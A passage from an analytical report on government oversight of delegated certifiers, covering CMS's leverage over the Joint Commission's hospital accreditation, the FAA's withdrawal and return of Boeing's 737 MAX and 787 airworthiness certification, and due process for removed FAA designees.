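Meanwhile, CMS used its existing powers on another Joint Commission programme, which accredited critical access hospitals. These hospitals are small and mostly rural. In 2004, CMS had introduced a requirement that their psychiatric and rehabilitation units meet the general hospital conditions as well as some special ones. When the Joint Commission applied to renew the programme in March 2008, CMS found significant gaps in the programme's standards for these units.

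CMS (2008) renewed its approval of the Joint Commission that October only conditionally, with 180 days of probation. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Approval of the Joint Commission's Continued Deeming Authority* (2009) lists about 45 changes the Joint Commission then made, including new requirements that laboratory services be available around the clock and that staff who give blood transfusions have special training. CMS lifted the condition after observing an inspection to check that the Joint Commission was applying the standards properly. The gaps had remained four years after CMS introduced the requirements, but the Joint Commission closed them within months once its approval depended on doing so.

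### What the Joint Commission changed for hospitals

The Joint Commission submitted its hospital application on 1 May 2009. CMS reviewed its finances, staffing, training and complaint handling, and compared its standards with Medicare's. Four members of the public commented. CMS published its approval on 27 November, the last of the 210 days the law allowed.

CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Approval of the Application by the Joint Commission* (2009) lists about 50 changes the Joint Commission had made, most of them to its requirements for hospitals. Among other things, each hospital now had to have an infection control officer, a pharmacist to supervise the pharmacy, and a qualified member of the medical staff in charge of emergency services. CMS had found some of the same gaps, including the one on emergency services, in the programme for critical access hospitals.

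Other changes affected how the Joint Commission inspected:

- All inspections for Medicare purposes had to be unannounced.
- Inspectors had to review a minimum number of inpatient records.
- Reports had to distinguish serious deficiencies from lesser ones.
- Inspections prompted by the more serious complaints had to take place within 45 days, unless patients were in immediate jeopardy, which called for a separate procedure.

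The list is evidence against VanAmringe's 2004 prediction that CMS's authority would make no difference to inspections, but it is weaker evidence that hospitals had been unsafe. A hospital may well have had an infection control officer before its accreditor required one, and some of the changes were trivial, such as adding a definition of "organ" to a glossary.

The clearest case of CMS overruling the Joint Commission concerned telemedicine, in which doctors treat patients remotely. CMS required the patient's hospital to check the doctor's credentials and authorise the doctor to practise there. The Joint Commission had a different approach and, as VanAmringe explained in *Joint Commission's hospital program OK'd for continued deeming authority from CMS* (2010), had left the issue until last while it tried to change CMS's mind. It failed and had to revise its standard, which it could have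 refused to do before the 2008 act. It now also needed CMS's approval for any substantial change to its standards or methods.

Some of the burden fell on hospitals. CMS wanted the Joint Commission's accreditations to match Medicare's certification numbers. VanAmringe warned that two hospitals with the same owner might therefore need separate governing bodies, or a single body that finished one hospital's business before starting on the other's.

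CMS approved the programme for four years from July 2010, although it could have granted six. It planned to visit the Joint Commission's offices and observe an inspection within the first year. The current approval, announced in CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Application From The Joint Commission* (2025), runs until July 2030.

### What would happen to hospitals after a removal

The 2008 act gave CMS the legal power to remove the Joint Commission. Whether it could use that power depends on what would happen to the hospitals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an ordinary withdrawal would follow this timetable:

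| Days after CMS publishes its decision | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | CMS publishes the withdrawal and its reasons |
| 30 | Deadline for the accreditor to notify its hospitals in writing |
| 60 | The withdrawal takes effect; deadline for hospitals to apply to another accreditor and tell the state agency |
| 240 | Deemed status ends for hospitals that met the 60-day deadline |

A hospital might have only 30 days to choose a replacement if it first learned of the withdrawal through its accreditor's letter. The accreditor can ask CMS to reconsider, but that procedure is available after the decision takes effect, according to the eCFR. Many of the accreditor's clients could have moved to other accreditors by the time it won.

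The timetable might be workable if a small accreditor lost recognition, but it would be very hard to meet if the Joint Commission did. Suppose the Joint Commission accredited 80% of the 3,332 accredited hospitals that CMS counted in 2019. About 2,670 would then need a new accreditor. The remaining accreditors, with about 670 hospitals inspected every three years, would normally carry out some 220 full inspections a year, so they would have to do about twelve years' work in eight months. They could hire the Joint Commission's former inspectors, but those inspectors would still need time to learn new standards and procedures.

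A hospital that misses the 60-day deadline comes under the state agency's authority. It does not automatically lose Medicare payment, and the rule sets no deadline for the state to inspect it. The immediate risk is therefore that hospitals could keep receiving Medicare money without a timely inspection.

State agencies could probably take over inspecting a small accreditor's hospitals, but not the Joint Commission's at short notice. They already spend most of their inspection capacity on nursing homes, and in 2019 they carried out only 99 validation surveys of hospitals. In 2004, CMS estimated that inspecting 5% of the Joint Commission's hospitals would cost $2.6 million to $4.8 million, which implies very roughly $50 million to $100 million, in 2004 prices, to inspect all of them once. That is small beside Medicare's spending on hospitals, and it would be harder to recruit and train enough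 nurses, engineers and other inspectors within months than to find the money. State agencies could not take over inspections for some other types of provider, because the law requires those providers to be accredited and does not allow state agencies to inspect them.

### Whether CMS has ever removed an accreditor

CMS does not appear to have ended the approval of any hospital accreditor that wanted to keep it. Such a decision would be hard to miss, since CMS must publish it with reasons, though a small programme for another type of facility could have lost approval without much notice.

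CMS has used probation more than once. On the day it published the Joint Commission's hospital approval, it announced a conditional approval for the American Association for Accreditation of Ambulatory Surgery Facilities, whose programme for outpatient surgery centres needed further revision. CMS could remove that approval on 30 days' notice if the association had not made the revisions by the end of a 180-day probation. Both this probation and the Joint Commission's in 2008 arose from applications for renewal. CMS based the Joint Commission's probation on the content of its written standards, not on deficiencies that inspectors had missed.

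### The 2026 limits on consulting

In September 2017 a *Wall Street Journal* investigation questioned accreditors' performance and pointed to possible conflicts of interest in accrediting hospitals while selling them advice. Three Republican committee chairs in the House then asked CMS about its oversight, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Congressional leaders concerned with lax federal oversight of accrediting organizations*. CMS opened its own investigation and sought public comments in 2018. This eventually led to the restrictions in CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), which take effect in June 2027.

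The final rule keeps the three bans on paid consulting that CMS proposed in 2024. Accreditors may not sell consulting to a client before its first inspection, in the twelve months before a repeat inspection, or in response to a complaint the accreditor has received. The bans also apply to any separate consulting company the accreditor uses.

The limits on paid consulting have substantial exceptions. An accreditor may sell consulting for 24 months after each inspection. Since inspections can be up to 36 months apart, it can advise a paying client for two-thirds of the cycle and then judge the results. Once a state agency has finished investigating a complaint, the accreditor may also help the facility correct serious deficiencies the agency found. Free advice and general education remain unrestricted.

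Two of the exceptions appear to permit consulting that the bans forbid. If an accreditor inspects a hospital every 30 months, the 24-month exception appears to permit consulting until six months before the next inspection, despite the twelve-month ban. The other exception permits consulting for facilities that the accreditor "does not accredit at the time", which also describes a new client awaiting its first inspection. CMS presumably did not intend this, but accreditors could argue that the wording allows it.

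Accreditors that sell consulting must run it through a separate division or company with its own staff. Accreditation staff may not market consulting to the facilities they accredit. An owner, inspector or other employee who has worked for a facility, invested in it or advised it within the past two years may not take part in its inspection or see the records. The rule also covers interests held by close relatives, including in-laws and grandparents.

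CMS weakened some disclosure requirements between the proposal and the final rule. It had proposed that accreditors report their consulting clients twice a year and submit insectors' declarations of interest annually. The final rule requires both only when CMS asks or when an accreditor applies for approval or renewal, so a conflict could go unreported for years if CMS doesn't ask. CMS kept its proposal that accreditors cancel the accreditation of any facility expelled from Medicare. According to its memo on the rule, it had found facilities that stayed accredited after expulsion.

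The rule does not address a concern GAO raised in 1999, that accreditors' boards typically included representatives of the industry they judged. The new restrictions apply only to owners, inspectors and employees, so they do not cover a hospital executive who sits on an accreditor's board but is neither an owner nor an employee.

If an accreditor breaks the consulting rules, CMS can open a formal review or terminate its approval. The new rules carry no fine, so they depend on the same threat of removal as the older ones.

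### Whether removability improved inspections

The events of 2008 and 2009 suggest that the Joint Commission changed its conduct because it could now lose its recognition. Before the act, CMS could only recommend changes to its hospital programme. Within a year and a half, the Joint Commission had made about 50 changes and given way on telemedicine. Some of these changes addressed weaknesses that the inspector general had criticised a decade earlier, including the handling of complaints. The threat of revocation may have worked without CMS carrying it out, so the absence of a revocation does not by itself prove that the threat was weak.

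Later inspection results are less encouraging. In 2019, hospital accreditors had an average disparity rate of 42%, more than twice the level that had once prompted a review. CMS is not known to have withdrawn any hospital accreditor's approval as a result. In 2026 CMS was still objecting that accreditors gave facilities advance notice of inspections, although the Joint Commission had agreed to make all its Medicare inspections unannounced in 2009. CMS did not name the accreditors.

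The changes to the standards cannot show whether inspectors became better at finding problems, and neither can the disparity rates, which are not comparable before and after 2008. A better test would have been to compare miss rates across the Joint Commission's programmes while its guarantee lasted, because the government could not remove recognition from its hospital programme but could remove it from several others. That comparison might have shown whether the threat of removal made a difference. But in 1999 the agency was carrying out validation surveys only for hospitals and laboratories, so it had no such results for the Joint Commission's home health, surgery and hospice programmes.

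The best-supported claim is that CMS can use renewal to make an accreditor rewrite its standards and procedures. Officials can find flaws in these by comparing documents, and the accreditor can correct them during probation without disrupting its clients. There is much less evidence that CMS can make inspectors more thorough by threatening to remove an accreditor. Removing a small accreditor would be practical, but CMS has carried out fewer validation surveys of small accreditors' hospitals, so it has less evidence to act on. It has had far more evidence about the Joint Commission, but other accreditors and the states could not take on the Joint Commission's hospitals within the time the rules allow.

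## Taking a delegated power back: the FAA and Boeing

The FAA was in a stronger position with Boeing than CMS was with the Joint Commission, because its own staff could do the work. In 2019 it took over the final check on every new 737 MAX, Boeing's best-selling airliner, and in 2022 it did the same for the larger 787. It did not hand all of this work back until July 2026. The takeover went fairly smoothly, but in January 2024 a 737 MAX that the FAA had certified ten weeks earlier lost a door-sized panel in flight.

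### How Boeing acts for the FAA

Boeing needs three kinds of approval before it can deliver an airliner. A type certificate approves the design. A production approval covers the factory, where Boeing must run a quality system that ensures each aircraft matches the design. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a single aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA issued the 787's type certificate in 2011, but every 787 built since then has needed its own airworthiness certificate.

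An inspector who checks a finished aircraft against its design may notice a badly fitted part but is unlikely to notice that the design is dangerous, because an aircraft built correctly to a dangerous design passes the check.

The FAA lets companies do some of its certification work under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it introduced in 2009 partly to ease its workload. By 2015 about 80 organisations had this authority, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG, 2015). Boeing's delegated tasks include inspecting aircraft, issuing airworthiness certificates and making engineering decisions about parts that depart from the approved design.

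The people who do this work, whom the FAA calls unit members, are Boeing employees who act for the FAA. Boeing had about 1,000 of them when an expert panel studied the company, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. FAA (2026) describes the unit as an independent group within the company. That independence depends on Boeing's managers, who must give unit members enough authority and time to work without pressure from the rest of the business.

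### Delegation and the 737 MAX crashes

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Investigators traced both crashes partly to a design fault in the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new flight-control software on every MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots.

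DOT OIG reported in February 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process for certifying that design, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. By 2016 the agency had delegated 87% of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's engineers, including the plans for flight controls and the stabiliser that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA therefore relied on information from Boeing's engineers, who knew the most about the software.

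DOT OIG also found that the structure of Boeing's unit did not give its members enough independence. Engineers in the FAA office that supervised Boeing had to split their time between certifying aircraft themselves and overseeing the people who certified on their behalf.

Delegation was one of several causes. The FAA's guidance also dealt poorly with new technology added to an old model, and information did not reach everyone who needed it. An FAA engineer with the same incomplete picture of MCAS might have approved it too. The stronger criticism is that the FAA had delegated so much that it was poorly placed to notice gaps in its own knowledge. The agency accepted all 14 of DOT OIG's recommendations. Two remain open, including one to update the rule on modified versions of existing aircraft.

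### What the FAA took back and what Boeing kept

The FAA was slow to ground the MAX. On 12 March 2019, after the second crash, it said its review gave no basis for grounding the aircraft, but it did so the next day because of new evidence. Boeing kept building the aircraft but could not deliver them. By November, an analyst expected Boeing to have up to 386 in storage at the end of the year, according to Fortune (2019).

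On 26 November 2019 the FAA wrote to Boeing that it would issue the airworthiness certificates for all new MAX aircraft itself. It gave the backlog as its reason. Far more aircraft were in storage than ever before, which the FAA had not considered when it gave Boeing's employees the authority. It did not base the decision on a finding that those employees had passed faulty aircraft, although its conditions for returning the power implied some doubt about Boeing's factory. AIN's *FAA To Take Full Control of Max Airworthiness Certification* (2019) quotes the first condition, "fully functional quality control and verification processes". Boeing also needed stable delivery processes, and its compliance, design and production processes had to meet all the standards for delegation.

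The FAA therefore withdrew a different power from the one that had failed. MCAS had passed through design approval, and an extra check on each finished aircraft would not have revealed the flaw. The FAA dealt with the design separately, reviewing the MAX for 20 months before an order of 18 November 2020 lifted the grounding and required design changes and new pilot training (FAA, 2021). Taking over the certificates let the agency control how the stored aircraft entered service and probably helped to restore public confidence, but it was a weak remedy for what had gone wrong in certification.

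In autumn 2020 Boeing found manufacturing defects in the 787, including gaps where sections of the fuselage joined. Its engineers required workers to fill any gap of more than five thousandths of an inch. Neither Boeing nor the FAA thought the defects an immediate danger, but Boeing delivered only 14 of the aircraft between October 2020 and February 2022, and 110 were waiting for repairs at the end of 2021. AviationPros' *When Boeing 787 Deliveries Resume, FAA Will Certify Each Plane Itself* (2022) reports that on 15 February 2022 the FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the 787 as well. This decision matched its cause better than the earlier one, because the problem was in production and inspecting each finished aircraft had some chance of finding it.

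The FAA also had more evidence about Boeing's unit by then. In August 2021 it had told the company that a substantial number of engineers doing certification work were worried about pressure from managers to speed up approvals. In November it found that some engineers Boeing had appointed to the unit lacked the required expertise.

| From | Who issued 737 MAX certificates | Who issued 787 certificates |
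|---|---|---|
| Before 26 November 2019 | FAA and Boeing | Boeing, for the FAA |
| 26 November 2019 | FAA | Boeing, for the FAA |
| 15 February 2022 | FAA | FAA |
| 29 September 2025 | FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks, for some aircraft | FAA and Boeing in alternate weeks, for some aircraft |
| 20 July 2026 | Boeing, for the FAA | Boeing, for the FAA |

The FAA withdrew one of Boeing's delegated functions, issuing certificates for two models, including the certificates Boeing needed to export them. Boeing kept its designation, its production approval and its other delegated tasks. For other certifiers, this would be called a reduction in scope, which is less severe than the outright termination that individual examiners face. Press reports often say that the FAA "revoked" Boeing's authority. The FAA wrote that it would "retain" the power, which is legally accurate because the certificates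 had always been the agency's to issue.

Some reports also misdate the withdrawal. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) attributes it to the panel failure of January 2024, but by then the FAA had been issuing every MAX certificate for more than four years. Since the accident came after the withdrawal, it is a test of how well the withdrawal worked rather than the reason for it.

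### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress responded to the crashes with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which dealt mainly with design approval and with pressure on unit members. The FAA may no longer delegate a finding of compliance for an airliner's critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond to those features. It must also approve the people a manufacturer selects for its unit. Both changes address the MCAS failure more directly than the FAA's takeover of airworthiness certificates did.

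The act also required the FAA to eliminate or minimise interference with unit members. The FAA waited until September 2022 to require companies to report allegations of interference and resolve them promptly. Boeing then proposed changes to its manual that left out details the FAA needed, and Boeing did not publish an approved version until June 2023.

DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) follows 34 such allegations. Before the new manual, Boeing took almost six months on average to tell the FAA about one. Afterwards it took no more than seven days, but it still omitted details that the FAA had to write back and request. The FAA had closed 14 of the 34 cases after an average of 335 days, and the other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days. In September 2023 the agency added a second layer of review to make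 its decisions more consistent, which lengthened the time allowed for its review from 30 days to 75.

A unit member who reported pressure from a manager could therefore wait more than a year for a ruling while still working at the same company. Such delays may discourage people from reporting, so the number of allegations is a poor measure of how much pressure there was.

The act also required an expert panel on safety culture and delegation at aircraft manufacturers. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had restructured the management of its unit, but that unit members still feared retaliation and managers could still retaliate through pay and rankings. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone and seven to the FAA alone. The FAA accepted all 53.

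### How much work the FAA took on

When the FAA issued its first certificate for a MAX after the grounding, each nose-to-tail inspection took roughly eight hours, according to The Air Current. The agency said then, as it had in 2019, that it had enough inspectors to keep up with Boeing's planned deliveries.

The FAA could plausibly do the inspections with its own staff. They carried out more than 900 before August 2023, nearly all of them from December 2020 onwards, or about 28 a month. If each took eight hours, that was roughly 225 hours of inspection a month. Even if each needed three people, four or five full-time inspectors could have done them all. Paperwork and repeat checks after repairs would add to the total, but the task was still small compared with inspecting thousands of hospitals. Boeing also assembled the aircraft at a few known sites, and the FAA already employed people who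 knew the standard.

The effect on deliveries is harder to establish. AviationPros predicted that the extra scrutiny would slow deliveries of both models. In September 2025, when Boeing got part of its authority back, American Machinist's *FAA Restores Some Aircraft Certification to Boeing* (2025) predicted that deliveries would speed up. Neither prediction measures a delay. For much of the period, the grounding and the 787 repairs, and later a limit on MAX production, held up far more aircraft. An eight-hour inspection could easily add days if an aircraft had to wait for an inspector, but it cannot explain a halt of many months.

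The FAA changed how inspections were scheduled. When Boeing's own unit did them, the company could present an aircraft at any time, which might leave unit members too little time to inspect it before delivery. The FAA required Boeing to book inspections, which helped the agency plan its work and removed one source of pressure. FAA managers thought pressure was most likely at this stage, since Boeing cannot deliver an aircraft without the certificate. The FAA could presumably have imposed the same booking rule on Boeing's unit without taking over the inspections.

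Taking over the inspection of finished aircraft also left FAA inspectors less time to watch assembly, an effect that staffing totals do not capture. The agency was not monitoring assembly well, even though it carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers from fiscal year 2021 to 2023, when its policy required only 54. Inspectors largely chose what to look at, often in areas they already knew, and they rarely came outside the first shift from Monday to Friday. Final assembly of the 737 and 787 involves more than 6,800 processes, some of which Boeing performs only on other shifts. The FAA did not keep a full list of the processes it had audited, so it could not tell which ones it had never audited.

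Inspectors also tended to treat recurring faults as separate events. They recorded 107 breaches related to inspection and testing at the 737 factory over the three years and classified only three as systemic. In one case Boeing used deficient work instructions on every aircraft, and the inspector still called the breach isolated. Boeing could correct a breach classified as isolated without finding its cause.

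DOT OIG describes a problem with 787 inspections that closer attention to production might have caught. Manufacturers are supposed to inspect the first part from a new production process in detail, and to repeat the inspection until the part meets every requirement. Only one of seven fuselage sections had a complete inspection of this kind, and it was also the only one with no reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did its first such inspection on the 534th section it built. Seven sections are too few to prove that the lack of complete inspections caused the errors, but an FAA inspector could have found the gap in the records years before anyone had to repair finished aircraft.

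### The first attempt to return the authority

In August 2023, FAA officials who oversaw Boeing began a request to return both sets of certificates. The official who drafted it told DOT OIG that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved. DOT OIG fitted a straight line to the monthly averages in the official's own 737 inspection data and found that the number of issues per inspection had risen by 0.091 a month, or nearly three issues per aircraft between December 2020 and July 2023. A trend that strong would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

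The trend does not support the claim that quality had improved. It also does not prove that Boeing's work was getting worse, because inspectors may have become more thorough with practice. For the 787, DOT OIG counted only three inspections before the request, which is too few to show a trend and oddly few for an agency that had controlled those certificates since February 2022.

The FAA also had no clear standard for deciding whether to return the authority. It told DOT OIG that criteria existed but could not produce them when asked. The conditions in its letters to Boeing were general, such as stable delivery processes, with no measure of when Boeing had met them. The managers who supported the request did not know that colleagues were still investigating allegations of pressure on unit members, although a reorganisation five months earlier had put both groups under the same branch.

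Those managers had one good argument. Boeing had made changes to protect unit members from pressure, and the FAA could not tell whether the changes worked until unit members resumed final inspections. This was a much better reason for a limited trial than for returning the authority outright. Senior officials had not approved the request when later events made it moot.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9 MAX, was climbing away from Portland, Oregon, when its left door plug came off at about 14,800 feet. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an extra emergency exit. The cabin lost pressure, and seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, according to *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents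 in the United States.

Four bolts should have held the plug in place. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that others could replace damaged rivets nearby. A photograph taken after the repair shows the plug closed again, with no bolts in the three visible positions. The aircraft left the factory without the bolts, and the plug moved gradually upwards over 154 flights before it came off, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*.

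Ebrahimji reports in *This Alaska Airlines Boeing lost its door plug in flight* that the aircraft received its airworthiness certificate on 25 October 2023. Boeing delivered it at the end of that month. Only FAA employees could issue certificates for the MAX between November 2019 and September 2025, so the FAA, not Boeing's unit, had certified this aircraft.

The FAA inspector was not necessarily careless. By the time an aircraft is ready for delivery, cabin panels and insulation cover the plug, and an eight-hour inspection does not involve taking the interior apart. The inspector would have needed a reason to look there, and Boeing's records were unreliable because the company tracked the removal of parts badly. Seven months after the accident, an FAA official told an NTSB hearing that the agency still had an open case against Boeing over the removal of installed parts (Fortune, 2024). If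 the records did not show that workers had opened the plug, the inspector would have seen no sign of a problem in them or in the cabin.

An inspector was much more likely to find the missing bolts on the factory floor, after the rivet repair and before the interior was refitted. The FAA could also have examined how Boeing recorded removed parts and required a better system. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, said that the safety deficiencies behind the accident should have been evident to both Boeing and the FAA. Her criticism applies more to the FAA's oversight of production than to the final inspection.

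The final inspections may still have been useful, despite one accident among more than 900 inspected aircraft. FAA inspectors were finding several issues on a typical aircraft, and some of those might have reached airlines if Boeing's unit had been under pressure to deliver. But the accident is strong evidence that independence at the last step cannot make up for poor observation of the earlier ones. Replacing the person who signs the certificate removes a conflict of interest, but the new signatory still works from the same finished aircraft and records.

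The FAA was already issuing MAX certificates itself when the accident happened, so it had to respond with other powers. It grounded 171 aircraft for inspection, and on 24 January it refused to let Boeing expand MAX production, which limited output to 38 a month. It also gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan to fix its quality problems.

The FAA also put more inspectors into the factories. Its administrator, Mike Whitaker, told a House subcommittee that about 25 would work on the MAX line at Renton and about six at the Wichita plant of Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages, according to AVweb's *Whitaker Describes Boeing Clampdown*. He later told senators that 11 were on the floor at Renton, with two more due by the end of the year. FOX 13 Seattle's *FAA assigned 11 inspectors to oversee 12K Boeing employees* reports that he called this an important change from relying largely on audits.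 The Renton figures of 25 and 11 may count different roles. Still, 11 inspectors among 12,000 employees could watch only a small part of the work.

### Restoration in stages

In October 2024 DOT OIG recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria for letting Boeing issue the certificates again. The FAA agreed to do so by 30 September 2025. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall designation for three years from 1 June, but continued to issue the MAX and 787 certificates itself.

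On 29 September 2025, one day before the deadline for the criteria, Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to observe critical stages of assembly, study trends in defects and check that employees could report safety problems without fear.

On 17 July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing would issue all the certificates for both models from 20 July. It cited eight months of data in which it and Boeing had made "comparable production quality findings". *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) quotes Bryan Bedford, by then the agency's head, as saying that Boeing was "doing much better". The FAA had also raised its limit on MAX production from 38 a month to 42 in 2025, and then to 47 in the summer of 2026, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying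 its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

Neither FAA announcement gives a threshold that Boeing had to meet, the number of aircraft each side inspected, or the number of faults each found. The agency may well have set criteria internally, but unless they are published, an outsider cannot tell whether Boeing met criteria set in advance or whether officials looked at the data and were satisfied, as they had been in 2023.

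The FAA also returned the authority before it was due to finish fixing its own oversight. Five of DOT OIG's 16 recommendations had target dates in September 2027 or March 2028. These five cover how the FAA plans audits, tracks repeated breaches, supervises suppliers and trains inspectors. Part of the case for relying on Boeing's final check is that FAA inspectors are more useful earlier in production, where they would need these improvements.

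### Comparing Boeing's weeks with the FAA's

The alternating weeks were a better test than anything the FAA had in 2023. Before they began, the FAA had only its own inspections, and a change in the number of faults could come from the factory or from the inspectors. Once the weeks alternated, the FAA and Boeing's unit inspected the same models from the same factories over the same months, so any improvement in production would have affected both sets of findings. A large, persistent difference between them would therefore have pointed to the inspectors. If Boeing's unit had recorded far fewer faults than the FAA, that would have suggested leniency. The FAA says it found no such gap.

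A fair comparison requires the FAA and Boeing's unit to inspect similar aircraft, and a fixed rota does not guarantee that. Boeing would have known whose week was coming and could in principle have held a troublesome aircraft back for a few days so that its own unit would inspect it. If the unit was also more lenient, its leniency would offset the extra faults in its aircraft, and both sides would report similar numbers. There is no evidence that Boeing did this. Assigning each aircraft at random shortly before its inspection would have ruled it out.

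Similar totals can also hide different mistakes. Each aircraft had one final inspection, by either the FAA or Boeing, so the data do not show what the other would have found. The Gujarat researchers dealt with this through back-checks. The FAA could have done something similar, and still could, by reinspecting a random share of the aircraft that Boeing had just passed.

Unit members also knew that the FAA would compare their findings with its own and that Boeing's authority depended on the result, so they and their managers had good reason to be careful. The risk of pressure is greater now that Boeing does all the final inspections and wants to build more aircraft each month. Eight months of good behaviour during a trial is limited evidence of how unit members would respond to such pressure.

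Rare faults are the hardest problem when comparing the FAA's inspections with Boeing's. If Boeing built about 42 MAX aircraft a month, each side would have had roughly 170 to inspect over eight months. If one aircraft in 200 had a serious hidden defect, there would be a 43% chance that none of Boeing's 170 had it, so Boeing's unit might never have had a chance to find it. And if the defect were behind a cabin panel, like the missing bolts, both sides would probably miss it and their findings would still agree.

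## Fair procedure: aviation examiners and a college accreditor

The FAA took more than six years to withdraw and then return two of Boeing's functions, but in 2023 it removed a hot-air balloon examiner two months after receiving an anonymous complaint. The US Department of Education took six years to remove a college accreditor for good, after a court and then a new administration undid its first attempt. The examiner had almost no legal right to a fair procedure, while the accreditor had notice, a public hearing, an appeal and a full review in court.

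### The power to remove an examiner

Congress gave the aviation regulator its power over private examiners in 1950. The *Amended Class Action Complaint* in a current lawsuit quotes the statute, which let officials rescind a delegation at any time and for any reason they considered appropriate. The regulator's own rules were at first more protective. Later that year, it said an engineering representative, who checks aircraft designs and repairs, could lose the role after a "proper investigation" had shown misuse of authority, carelessness or incompetence. In 1954 it also allowed removal for any reason it considered appropriate, as the statute did.

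The FAA now follows a set procedure when it removes a designee for cause. The employee who supervises the designee investigates, collects evidence and looks for a pattern in past records. The FAA need not tell the designee about the case during the investigation. If the supervisor then starts a termination, the designee must stop work at once and has 15 days to respond. A review panel has 45 days from the start of the termination to report whether the case was investigated and whether termination is justified. According to the pilots' association AOPA, the panel has at least three members, including national policy staff. The official who appointed the designee then makes the final decision.

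That official also convenes the panel, and sits on it when the designee holds several designations. The panel is therefore a check by colleagues rather than by an independent judge. A designee removed for other reasons, such as a lack of work, gets no investigation or panel but may reapply.

Designees used to be able to appeal within the FAA after being removed. Lasky, Puglia and Matlach's *Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) quotes a January 2025 email in which the FAA confirmed that it had replaced the appeal with an "ability to respond". The change has one advantage for designees, because officials now hear their defence before committing to a decision. But once the decision is final, nobody else in the agency has to review it.

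### What the courts will review

Randy Steenholdt was an engineering representative who approved aircraft repairs. FAA staff became concerned about his work in 1997, counselled him in 1998 and narrowed his authority in 1999. The agency refused to renew it in 2001, after two internal reviews. Some of his clients blamed a personal conflict with his supervisor.

The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, would not consider who was right. In *Steenholdt v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Judge Sentelle (2003) reasoned that a court needs a legal standard for judging an agency's decision, and that "any reason" supplies none. Steenholdt argued that the court could at least ask whether substantial evidence supported the decision. Sentelle replied, "substantial evidence of what?", since there would always be evidence that the FAA had acted at some time and for some reason.

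Courts do check whether the FAA followed its own procedures. In *Lopez v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Judge Rogers (2003) explained that an agency must follow rules it has written to protect individuals, even if no statute required it to write them. The FAA had given Carlos Lopez, another engineering representative, less than the 30 days' notice its rules required. He still lost, because he had answered every charge with a lawyer's help and could not show that more time would have changed his defence. A designee must show that the FAA fell substantially short of its procedures and that this caused prejudice, meaning it damaged the designee's ability to contest the removal.

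Lopez also claimed a constitutional right to a fair procedure. The Fifth Amendment protects people from losing liberty or property without due process, but a designation counts as property only if the holder is legally entitled to keep it. Rogers held that Lopez had no such entitlement because the statute let the FAA end the designation at will. He had no protected liberty interest either, because losing the designation did not automatically bar him from other jobs or destroy his professional reputation.

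The FAA's case against Joseph Sheble shows how much evidence the agency can gather when it chooses to. In 2011 it assessed the risk posed by all 1,013 of its pilot examiners, who give the practical tests for pilot certificates. Judge Srinivasan reports in *Sheble v. Huerta* (2014) that Sheble was among the six with the highest risk, because he gave many tests and passed an unusually large share of applicants. Seven inspectors observed him and found that he gave an applicant correct answers and skipped required manoeuvres. The FAA retrained him, but when three inspectors watched him again fourteen months after the first observation, they found that he still omitted required parts of the test and accepted wrong answers. The agency removed him the following month.

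Sheble complained that his termination letter was too vague. It listed five failings, such as not testing "beyond the rote level", but gave no examples of them. Srinivasan held that the letter was specific enough because it followed the FAA's template and inspectors had told Sheble the details in person. He also remarked that the FAA had not explained why it could not have given Sheble the inspectors' report.

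Other pilot examiners have also lost in court. The D.C. Circuit (2017) again refused to review the merits when Anthony Fizer challenged his removal. Geoffrey Orlandi had kept about $800 from an applicant who proved ineligible for the test, and argued that his supervisors should have warned him about his fee policy. The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Orlandi v. Nolen* (2024), reasoning that the FAA could not remove examiners "at any time" if it first had to let them correct their misconduct.

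### The balloon examiner

Elizabeth Wright-Smith had tested balloon pilots for ten years without a negative evaluation on record. In July 2023, someone anonymously told the FAA's hotline that she had threatened a repair shop in Albuquerque to stop it servicing a rival's balloons. Her supervisor suspended her and read the complaint to her at an interview. She denied making a threat but acknowledged speaking privately with one of the owners about the rival.

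According to the FAA's internal report, both owners confirmed the allegation in person. They later contradicted this in written statements, which the investigators disregarded and the FAA never showed to Wright-Smith or the court. In September the FAA sent her a termination notice with three stock reasons, including "lack of integrity", and a sentence saying an investigation had substantiated the complaint. She appealed within the agency, submitting sworn statements in which both owners denied that she had made the threat, and lost.

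In *Wright-Smith v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2024), the Tenth Circuit held that the FAA had broken its own rules by giving Wright-Smith "conclusions, not reasons" for removing her as an examiner. The court also rejected the FAA's argument that an internal appeal covered only whether officials had followed the required steps. But it upheld the removal because she plainly knew what she was accused of, having quoted the complaint almost word for word in her appeal.

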